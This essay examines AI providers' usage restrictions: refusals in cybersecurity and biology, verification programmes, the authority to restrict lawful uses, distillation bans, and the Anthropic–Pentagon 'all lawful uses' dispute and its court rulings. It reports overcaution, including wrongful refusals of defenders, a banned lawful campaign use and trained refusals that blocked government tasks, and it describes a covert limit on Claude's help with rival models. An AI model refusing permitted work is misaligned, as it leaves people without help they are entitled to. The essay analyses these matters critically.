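Refusals are most likely to prevent harm when the attacker is unskilled or impulsive, or when the attack needs abilities that only the leading models have. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. Most attackers therefore depend on models that others supply, which gives the suppliers some power over them.

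Delaying access to a capability is valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in June, the software's owner releases a repair in July, and open models become able to find the same flaw in December. The delay protects users who install the repair before December, but only postpones the harm for everyone else. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. The NCSC's chief executive credits AI with helping to find and fix flaws faster.

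Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that companies' guardrails will fail in the long term because people will run smaller, cheaper open models themselves. That is a strong argument against expecting restrictions to prevent harm permanently, but a six-month delay can still be useful. Because the delay is temporary, wrongful refusals do more harm during those months. A provider that blocks attackers and defenders equally wastes much of that time, because defenders can't use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers catch up.

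When a strict provider such as Anthropic refuses to answer a biology question, the user can often get the answer from another model straight away. Marshall and colleagues found that one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that they thought models should refuse. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

The test recorded whether a model gave the substance of what was requested, but not whether the answer was accurate or complete enough to help someone cause harm. Marshall and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which help from mid-2025 models produced no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' laboratory work, though novices showed signs of improvement on some steps. Many participants failed to finish the work with or without AI, which made a real effect harder to detect. Newer models may help more, in which case a weaker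 open model would be a poorer substitute for them.

### Attacks that nobody sees

A provider's threat report can count only the accounts it caught. If the provider closes 500 accounts one year and 1,000 the next, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved while misuse stayed the same. The 95% catch rate in the worked example would also be hard to measure in practice, because the provider would have to know how many malicious requests it missed. Tests with simulated attackers give an estimate, but real attackers may behave differently.

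Nobody can observe the attacks that refusals prevented. A user who left after a refusal may have been an intruder who gave up, an intruder who switched to another model, or a student who lost interest. The rise in attacks since September shows that restrictions haven't stopped AI-assisted attacks, but it doesn't show how many they prevented. The rise might have been larger without them, and models and attack software improved over the same period.

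The burden on lawful users is easier to measure. A provider could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of blocked requests and publish the share that appeared legitimate, broken down by field and level of access. Reviewers would still misjudge some users' intentions, but the published rate would replace the 2% guess with a figure from real traffic. The provider could also track what verified users do after it relaxes their safeguards. Neither method would reveal how many attackers moved to an open model, because the provider can't observe them after they leave.

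## Whether a company has the authority to decide

Nobody can count the attacks that a refusal prevents, so whoever sets the restrictions has to judge on incomplete evidence. The main objection to restricting more than the law does is that a company lacks the authority to make that judgement, even if it judges well.

1. Deciding which lawful acts people can perform is a public power.
2. Whoever holds a public power needs authorisation from the people it affects and must be accountable to them.
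3. A few AI providers now hold such a power without that authorisation or accountability.
4. So they should enforce the law and do no more.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. A provider that enforced only the law would still have a great deal to decide, such as how much proof of permission to demand from a security tester. It would also have to decide, without a trial, who had broken the law, which looks at least as much like a public power as choosing customers does. Someone who accepts all three premises could instead conclude that providers need authorisation and oversight for whatever restrictions they impose.

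### Refusing and forbidding

Defenders of provider discretion respond to the first premise by distinguishing declining to help from forbidding, and they are right about most refusals. If Claude won't design a rifle, the manufacturer's engineers can still use ordinary design software, and nobody will fine or imprison them for it. A legislature that banned the rifle would stop them whatever tools they had.

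The distinction between refusing to help and forbidding the work is less convincing when people have come to depend on the help. Suppose a security firm has rebuilt its service around Mythos and signed contracts that its staff could not fulfil by hand. If Anthropic withdraws access, the firm may still lawfully do the work, but it can't fulfil those contracts. An applicant rejected at the start only misses an advantage. Existing customers therefore have a stronger claim to fair treatment than applicants.

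*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), argues that private AI rules resemble public ones because they set the terms of speech and access for people around the world. Scale alone can't settle whether they do, since a large publisher also rejects thousands of manuscripts. It matters more whether the people turned away can get something equivalent elsewhere.

### Freedom of conscience

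People should not have to take part in what they believe is wrong, and that remains true when they form a company. This argument is a good defence of the rifle ban but a poor one for a rule that mainly protects revenue. A company that waived its principles for its most valuable customers would also have trouble relying on it.

Under many codes of medical ethics, doctors may decline a procedure on grounds of conscience, but they should tell the patient openly and still treat emergencies. An AI provider could likewise say plainly when it is refusing and make exceptions for urgent defensive work.

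Anthropic nearly failed the first of these conditions. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company had a policy that would have covertly limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing competing AI models. Users who don't know that a model's help is limited can't complain or look for another model. After researchers objected, Anthropic said it would make those safeguards visible.

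### Other suppliers and market concentration

How easily users can go elsewhere depends on the use. In Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers, 23 had no rule naming weapons, but only 8 had no rule against training on their outputs or building a competing service. The argument that users can go elsewhere was therefore much weaker for a rule that protects providers from competition than for a rule on weapons.

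If suppliers decide independently, their number greatly affects the chance that all of them refuse a particular lawful use. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse is 50% with one supplier, 12.5% with three, and about 0.1% with ten. If all ten copy the same industry standard, however, the chance goes back up to 50%, because ten suppliers with one policy offer no more choice than a single supplier.

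A provider's power over a capability depends on how many suppliers offer a model good enough for the job. When OpenAI launched its trusted access pilot in February 2026, it expected many providers to offer cyber-capable models soon, including open-weight ones. Open models have since come within six or seven months of the leading closed ones on cybersecurity. A provider's power over any one capability therefore fades as others catch up, but each new generation of models can renew it. Even a temporary lead matters to users with urgent needs, such as a hospital under attack, which can't wait six months for an equivalent model.

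*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites a finding that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. This shows that companies build most of these models and universities build few, but not whether production is concentrated in a small number of companies.

The harder a restriction is to avoid, the more harm it may prevent, but the more power it gives the company over what people can do. So a provider that says its refusals stop attackers can't also fully rely on the claim that honest users can go elsewhere. Verifying users eases this conflict because honest users can then get access more easily than attackers can.

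### Arbitrary power

In political philosophy, the republican tradition treats freedom as the absence of arbitrary power over a person. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination to technology companies. On this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other can make. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave still has to keep the master happy, and so is not free. Pettit compares freedom to having open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without consequences.

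Hamilton writes about social media and advertising, but the definition also fits verification programmes. Anthropic may withdraw Defense Access at its sole discretion, so a freelance security tester who has it may hesitate to publish criticism of the company's products, even if Anthropic never withdraws her access. The power is most arbitrary over the customers who bring in the least revenue, because Anthropic would lose only one subscription by closing her account but far more by cutting off Microsoft.

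The tester's dependence is much milder than the slave's, because she can leave. Some philosophers reject Pettit's republican view and define freedom as the absence of interference, in which case a power that the company is unlikely to use matters much less. But Pettit's view explains why a generous policy doesn't fully answer the authority objection, since the company can still change the policy.

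Republican theorists accept some interference. Pettit's example is an alcoholic who is grateful to the person who locks up the drink. But these theorists want the weaker party to have some means of holding the stronger one to account. That demand supports appeals and outside review more than it supports limiting providers to enforcing the law.

### The provider or the customer

Wang proposes dividing the authority between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own work. Suppose a company's AI agent is about to send case files to an outside law firm. The provider can't tell whether the company has approved the firm or whether the files are going to a personal account. The company knows both of these things and will be held responsible for a mistake. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems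 they did not fully control.

Wang accepts that providers should control access to dangerous capabilities, because they see those capabilities first, but would give deployers the final say over particular actions. This split seems sensible for penetration testing. The provider would decide which firms get a model that writes exploits, and an approved firm would decide which of its clients' systems to test and when.

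The argument for letting deployers decide is that the decision should belong to whoever bears the consequences. In Wang's comparison, the deployer does better on five of six criteria, and the provider only on seeing risks from advanced models. These criteria suit ordinary business decisions, where a business bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, but mistakes with dual-use technology can do much of their harm to strangers. If a testing firm loses control of an exploit that then shuts down a hospital, the harm falls on patients and doctors who had no say in the firm's precautions.

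The same fact weakens the authority objection. A provider that answers every lawful request also decides for people who never authorised it to, because it exposes them to any customers who turn out to be dangerous.

### Current policies and the rule of law

Lawyers have long had standards for distinguishing the rule of law from arbitrary rule. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws should, among other things, be general, public, clear and fairly stable, and should apply only to future conduct. Most accounts of the rule of law also require that someone affected by a decision can have it reviewed. The current policies partly meet these standards.

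| Standard | Where the policies meet it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their usage policies | They don't publish exactly what their filters block, and OpenAI doesn't say how it weighs its access criteria |
| General | The rules apply to all users by default | Both companies can agree on exceptions with chosen customers |
| Stable | Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of its November changes | Filters can change while the policy stays the same |
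| Reviewable | OpenAI users can appeal, and both companies accept reports of mistaken blocks | The company reviews its own decisions, and rejected applicants get no promise of individual reasons |

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because exact details of a filter would help attackers get past it. This justification is weaker for access criteria. Knowing how the criteria are weighted could help an honest applicant prepare a better application, while a criminal would still have to fake the evidence.

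Rijo counts five versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, two of them in the same month. Businesses can tolerate that pace, and Anthropic offers to email customers when the policy changes. A more serious problem for stability is that a tester can lose the model's help overnight because of a filter that no policy update mentions.

Anthropic's policy is weakest on generality where it allows exceptions. Anthropic may tailor restrictions for certain government customers if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". There may be good reasons to treat an elected government differently from a private buyer, but the policy lists no criteria that an outsider could use to check the decision.

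Anthropic's power to act on suspicion raises a similar problem. Suspicion can justify a temporary limit while staff investigate, just as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud because the money could disappear before it has proof. Permanent termination should require more evidence, but Anthropic's policy allows it on the same grounds as a warning.

Abiri calls public, stable and consistent rules "thin" legality. "Thick" legality also requires that a political community write the rules, give reasons that people can understand and let them object. Survey evidence from China shows that legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents more likely to see policies as legitimate, including online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. This is a reason for providers to write clearer rules. But Abiri is concerned with whether people believe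 power is rightful, and orderly procedure can persuade them to accept a bad rule.

A provider could claim that the public has already authorised its restrictions, because users accept the terms and the law lets private sellers choose their customers. That claim is reasonable where many sellers compete. But where only two or three companies sell a capability that users need, users have little choice but to accept the terms, and a general freedom to choose customers is weak evidence that legislators meant to let those companies control a whole kind of lawful work.

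### OpenAI's statement on gatekeeping

OpenAI has itself expressed doubts about this kind of power. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), the company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and to have software increasingly apply them instead of staff.

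In the same announcement, OpenAI added new tiers of access. It limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse security work less often, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that customers might face limits if they used the model in ways that OpenAI could not monitor. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations in the programme, which ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises.

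The tiers are consistent with the statement if "centrally decide" means picking a short list of favoured customers by hand. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's policy plan rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a small number of selected organisations. A rule that admits anyone who proves their identity and secures their account is a real alternative to such a list, because applicants can predict the result and OpenAI's staff have little room for favouritism.

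The tiers are inconsistent with the statement if it means that OpenAI should not decide at all. The company wrote the criteria, so the decision is still made centrally even if software applies them. Its practice has also moved away from the April promise. One of its current criteria, how much an applicant would help the wider cybersecurity field, is hard to measure objectively. A freelancer who passes every check open to individuals still gains nothing on the newest models.

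OpenAI may be right to be this cautious, given what the newer models can do. But it has then judged that it is both practical and appropriate to decide centrally who gets the strongest defensive tools, and it should defend that judgment.

### The ban on training rival models

Companies may also use their power to serve their own interests. Bans on distillation, which means training other models on a provider's outputs, are a good test case because they protect the company and perhaps the public too.

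Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the public case against illicit distillation by listing it as one of seven areas of harm, alongside surveillance, biological misuse and weapons development. A distilled model without the original's safeguards is a real risk, but listing distillation with biological misuse doesn't show that it does comparable damage.

Critics find Anthropic's complaint about distillation hypocritical. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*, called it ironic that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, given how Anthropic built the model. AI developers have trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. The charge of hypocrisy hurts the credibility of a company that presents the ban on distillation as a matter of principle, but it has no bearing on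 whether a copied model would be dangerous.

A better test is whether the ban covers the same models as one written only for safety. Such a ban would cover any model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards but permit a harmless rival chatbot. OpenAI's rule fails this test because it covers only substitutes for its products. Anthropic's rule covers the dangerous models, but it also covers a hospital's small program for sorting letters, and Anthropic decides which projects to authorise, including those of its competitors.

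A restriction can be justified even when the motives for it are mixed. A pharmacy, for example, locks up its opioids to protect both its stock and its neighbours. But a company that profits from a rule is a poor judge of whether the public needs it, so rules like this one most need outside review.

### The campaign-targeting change

A provider can also restore a lawful use it has banned. In June 2024, Anthropic's policy banned using Claude to promote any candidate, party or issue. In August 2025, Anthropic narrowed its political rules after users said the rules hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, but it kept a ban on voter and campaign targeting. The November 2026 policy no longer contains the rule, quoted by Rijo, against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

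Before 12 November, Anthropic's policy prohibited a candidate's staff from using Claude to tailor letters to what the campaign knew about each voter, for example by writing to parents about school funding and to retired people about pensions. The policy now allows this if the letters are honest. It still forbids deception, including fake accounts, false information about voting and hidden sponsorship.

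There is no sign that a change in the law prompted this. US campaigns could lawfully tailor messages to individual voters before the policy changed and still can. European Union law had become stricter. Under rules that took full effect in October 2025, online political advertisers can use people's personal data to target them only with their explicit consent. Anthropic attributes its yearly revisions to its models' changing capabilities and to customer feedback.

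The old ban stayed in force through the US midterm elections on 3 November, so campaigns that followed it went without help that was legal the whole time. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about one conversation in 50,000 included requests that broke its election rules. That rate can't show whether the ban was worth having. It may be low because few people wanted to break the rules, or because those who did went elsewhere.

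The reversal supports the authority objection, because a company decided twice what help campaigns could get from its models, and voters had no say either time. It also shows that private rules have the advantage of being quick to correct. Anthropic took five weeks to remove a restriction it no longer thought right, whereas a mistaken statute can last for decades. The change brought Anthropic's policy closer to US law, though the company could restore the ban next year.

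### Ways to make the power accountable

Publishing the criteria is the simplest remedy. It addresses the complaint that restrictions are unpredictable, because customers can plan around a rule they know. It does little for customers who think the rule itself is wrong.

Telling people about a decision and the reasons for it lets them find mistakes and look for alternatives. A provider can't write a personal explanation for each of the thousands of requests its filters block every day. Abiri accepts that individual explanations are sometimes impractical, and suggests stable published principles instead, with short letters explaining decisions that have serious consequences. In a verification programme, an automatic message could name the rule behind a blocked request, and a member of staff could explain a rejected application or a closed account. Some reasons would have to stay vague to avoid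 revealing how the company detects misuse.

An appeal deals with errors in particular cases. Abiri recommends a separate appeals unit with short published deadlines, and says that silence should not count as a refusal. This would help a tester whom a filter has mistaken for an intruder, but not an arms maker, because the rifle ban was correctly applied and the people hearing the appeal would work for the company that wrote it.

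Outside review addresses the complaint that companies act with impunity. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that publishes reasoned opinions on Meta's moderation decisions. Abiri thinks such bodies can make decisions fairer, but notes that the board depends on Meta to supply data and carry out its decisions. A reviewer of an AI provider would need irrevocable access to the provider's records and the power to order a remedy. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a weaker model. It lets users of online platforms take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Reviewers of AI refusals would also need security clearance or something similar, since some of the blocked material would be dangerous.

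None of these remedies provides the authorisation that the second premise requires. Review can show that a company applies its rules fairly, but not why the company should be making them. Legislation can provide that authorisation, which is one reason to share Henderson and Lemley's preference for statute over private terms. A statute could set minimum restrictions that every provider must impose and maximum restrictions that none may exceed, and leave the choices in between to each company. The minimum might require identity checks before a model writes working exploits. The maximum might forbid a provider from refusing a verified hospital during an attack, or from rejecting customers because they compete with it.

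Such a law would leave providers some discretion, within limits that elected representatives had chosen. But a maximum could face a First Amendment challenge, and legislators might set a minimum that was out of date before it took effect. The law would also bind only one country, and American voters can't authorise restrictions on a security tester in Kenya. Abiri suggests that providers with worldwide reach start from a publicly written set of rules and add local ones, in which case the same model could refuse a request in one country and answer it in another.

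## Government customers and the demand for "all lawful uses"

A government has a better claim than most customers to decide how it uses an AI model, because it answers to voters and the provider doesn't. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) relied on this claim when it told Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a customer use an AI system for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning that its product endangers national security, and used the designation to exclude it from procurement. Two federal courts have ruled on the designation, with opposite results.

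### From contract talks to exclusion

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While both bans were in force, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

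In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, from December until early March. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

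The two sides also clashed over a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

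Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 Act lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

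Amodei announced on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

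### What Anthropic could control

The California court found that the usage restrictions were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through contractors' platforms. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably never have found out about the breach of its terms.

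In his memo justifying the designation, Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Government lawyers later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that the company could hide changes in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before approving it, and that the government had given no concrete reason to think Anthropic planned to hide changes.

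Anthropic does, however, control how it trains each version of Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit emphasised that the company builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Government lawyers had cited CDC prompts that Claude refused, although those went to the ordinary commercial model.

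The two courts' descriptions are compatible, because the contract banned mass surveillance while other limits came from training. Testing can reveal many trained refusals before deployment, but it can't cover every situation that might arise in a war. If the Pentagon kept an old, well-tested version forever, it would fall behind as models improve.

### Whether a restriction is a veto

The Pentagon argues that an elected government decides how to use force within the law, and that a supplier who restricts lawful military uses takes part of that decision for itself. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that a supplier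 creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on.

Anthropic accepted the first part of this argument, with Amodei writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a company that refuses to help with something doesn't forbid it if the customer can get the help elsewhere, and Hegseth himself told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

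The veto argument is more convincing once the military depends on a model. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so a commander who ran into a restriction during a war might have gone months without a substitute. Terms such as "mass surveillance" also need interpreting, and a commander can't wait for lawyers to agree on what they mean.

According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. The court treated this as an offer of flexibility. It also came closer to a veto than anything else in the negotiations, because Anthropic would have approved or rejected particular operations. A fixed restriction with no exceptions would have been less flexible but given the company less say over operations.

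The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That worry is reasonable with a supplier that often revises its usage policy, but the two sides could have addressed it by fixing the restrictions for the length of the contract.

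### Anthropic's reasons for the two restrictions

Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that it wasn't yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company knows a lot about how its models fail, so its opinion deserves weight. But the Pentagon can run its own tests, and it knows more about combat. The Pentagon could also argue that it is responsible for its own mistakes, but many of the people those mistakes would kill are civilians who have no say. If reliability is the only problem, Anthropic should drop the restriction once a model passes tests that both sides accept.

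A more reliable model would make the surveillance problem worse. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The clearest gap in the law concerns data that the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar information. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchases. The House passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

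AI makes this gap more important because it makes the data much cheaper to analyse. Suppose an agency buys records on a million people, and an analyst needs two hours to profile each person. The work would take about 1,000 analysts a year and, at $60 an hour, cost $120 million. If a model could do it for 50 cents a person, it would cost $500,000. The law would be the same, but people would have lost the protection that the expense used to give them. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in 2012 that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical.

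A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, and the dispute was mainly about who decides. But the two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Buying records on a million Americans and having a model profile them all would be mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, and much of it could be lawful.

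### How much "lawful" limits a government

Unlike a security tester, the Pentagon writes some of the rules that determine what it may do. No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive, which the department can revise. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The laws of war also apply, but they don't expressly require a person to approve each strike. The Constitution and several statutes limit the Pentagon's surveillance, but the executive branch writes many of the detailed procedures for handling Americans' data.

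The government customer also decides, at least at first, what the law means. For years, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk with the approval of a secret court. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised this. Until then, the government would have said that an "all lawful uses" clause let it analyse those records with AI.

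Critics usually reply that courts and legislatures should correct the government, and the phone records case partly supports them. Congress ended the bulk collection that same year, and its decision bound every agency and supplier. Anthropic's refusal restricts only Anthropic's models, and the company can reverse it without anyone's approval.

But the public learned about the phone records programme only because of a leak in 2013. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Courts and legislatures are therefore a better remedy for autonomous weapons, which Congress can debate openly, than for secret surveillance. Even where courts and legislatures work well, a company can decline to take part while they decide.

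### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Her ruling covered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, one of the two statutes.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The statute also lets the Secretary exclude a supplier only from certain sensitive systems, but Hegseth's ban would have stopped an aircraft maker with one military contract from using Claude even to answer questions from airline passengers.

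Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in force for two years before anyone called them a security risk, and officials did so only after the dispute became public. Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also kept negotiating with the company and later discussed working together on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

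She held that constitutional due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A short conversation might have cleared up Michael's mistaken belief that the company could switch Claude off.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had also used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined in April to suspend the exclusion, describing Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

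| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the product | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Main reason the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| When notice was due | Before the government acted | Afterwards, because of the urgency |
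| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stays in force |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can be a risk under § 4713 without any bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Under that reading, Anthropic qualified as a risk because it controls what Claude will do, even if its intentions were good.

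Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

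The text partly supports the majority, since § 4713 refers to "any person" where § 3252 refers to an adversary, and the word "maliciously" applies to only one item in § 4713's list. But the majority's reading also covers much ordinary business. A company that licenses mapping software for 100 users and locks out the 101st also controls its product to deny someone its use. The main protection left for such a company is that the Secretary must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority let him make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when the legislative record points to a different kind of threat.

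The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, so the two rulings on the statutes are compatible. The courts' accounts of the government's motives are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute. In its summary, the D.C. Circuit says the Pentagon did not exclude Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin focused mainly on Anthropic's public statements about the Pentagon's own demands, and those statements gave officials a more immediate reason to retaliate.

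### What the rulings leave open

Neither court ruled that Anthropic must supply Claude for all lawful uses, or that the government must remain a customer on Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. The D.C. Circuit decided only that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. Anthropic can therefore still refuse, as private sellers generally can, but the appeals ruling makes refusal more expensive. Any customer that dislikes a provider's terms can take its business elsewhere, but the Pentagon can also stop its contractors from using the provider on Pentagon work.

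Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a provider to drop its restrictions. Regulations under the Act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were such terms. The government might have replied that the rule is about things like payment and delivery. An order to retrain Claude would also have raised the question of whether the government was compelling speech.

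On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases don't show how often the full court declines to rehear such rulings.

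### OpenAI's contract and the draft procurement clause

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had protected against them in other ways. It said it would run the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards and keep its staff involved. It also said the contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at the time, so the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by changing those rules later. If the contract works that way, it partly solves the problem of a customer that can rewrite its own rules.

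Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. His criticism had some basis in the published wording on weapons, which barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control.

After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a contract term prohibiting the intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. This addresses the gap that worried Anthropic, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the government describes as incidental. Because the law allows so much use of bought data, the term looks much like the kind of restriction that the Pentagon had told Anthropic no supplier could impose, although the Pentagon could say that it only restates existing law.

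The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, proposed a stricter rule in March 2026. Its draft clause would let the government use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would forbid the system to refuse requests because of the supplier's own policies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, but this clause would also cover refusals that a developer had trained into its model. A provider might have to build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic already does with Claude Gov. After suppliers objected, the agency extended the comment period into April and left the clause out of the contract update it was drafted for.

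### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has shown that a provider can withdraw services from a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and said on 25 September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft relied on its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and did not claim that the unit had broken Israeli law.

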